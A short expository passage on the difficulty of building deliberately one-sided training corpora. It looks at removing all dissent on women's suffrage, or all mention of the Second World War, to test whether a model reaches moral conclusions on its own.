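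Researchers testing whether a model can reach a moral conclusion by itself have good reason to remove all dissent, old and new, from its training corpus. The resulting corpus is deliberately one-sided, so nobody should use the model as a picture of its era. Such a corpus would also be very hard to build, because people who defend a practice often quote its critics in order to answer them. A pamphlet against women's suffrage, for example, may set out the case for it at length. Yakura and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with their proposed experiment, in which a model would learn about the years up to 1950 without the Second World War. Nearly all text from those years refers to the war, so they conclude that researchers would have to construct the corpus because filtering would not be enough. If the same is true of women's suffrage, researchers would have to write part of the corpus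 themselves, which could introduce their own values.
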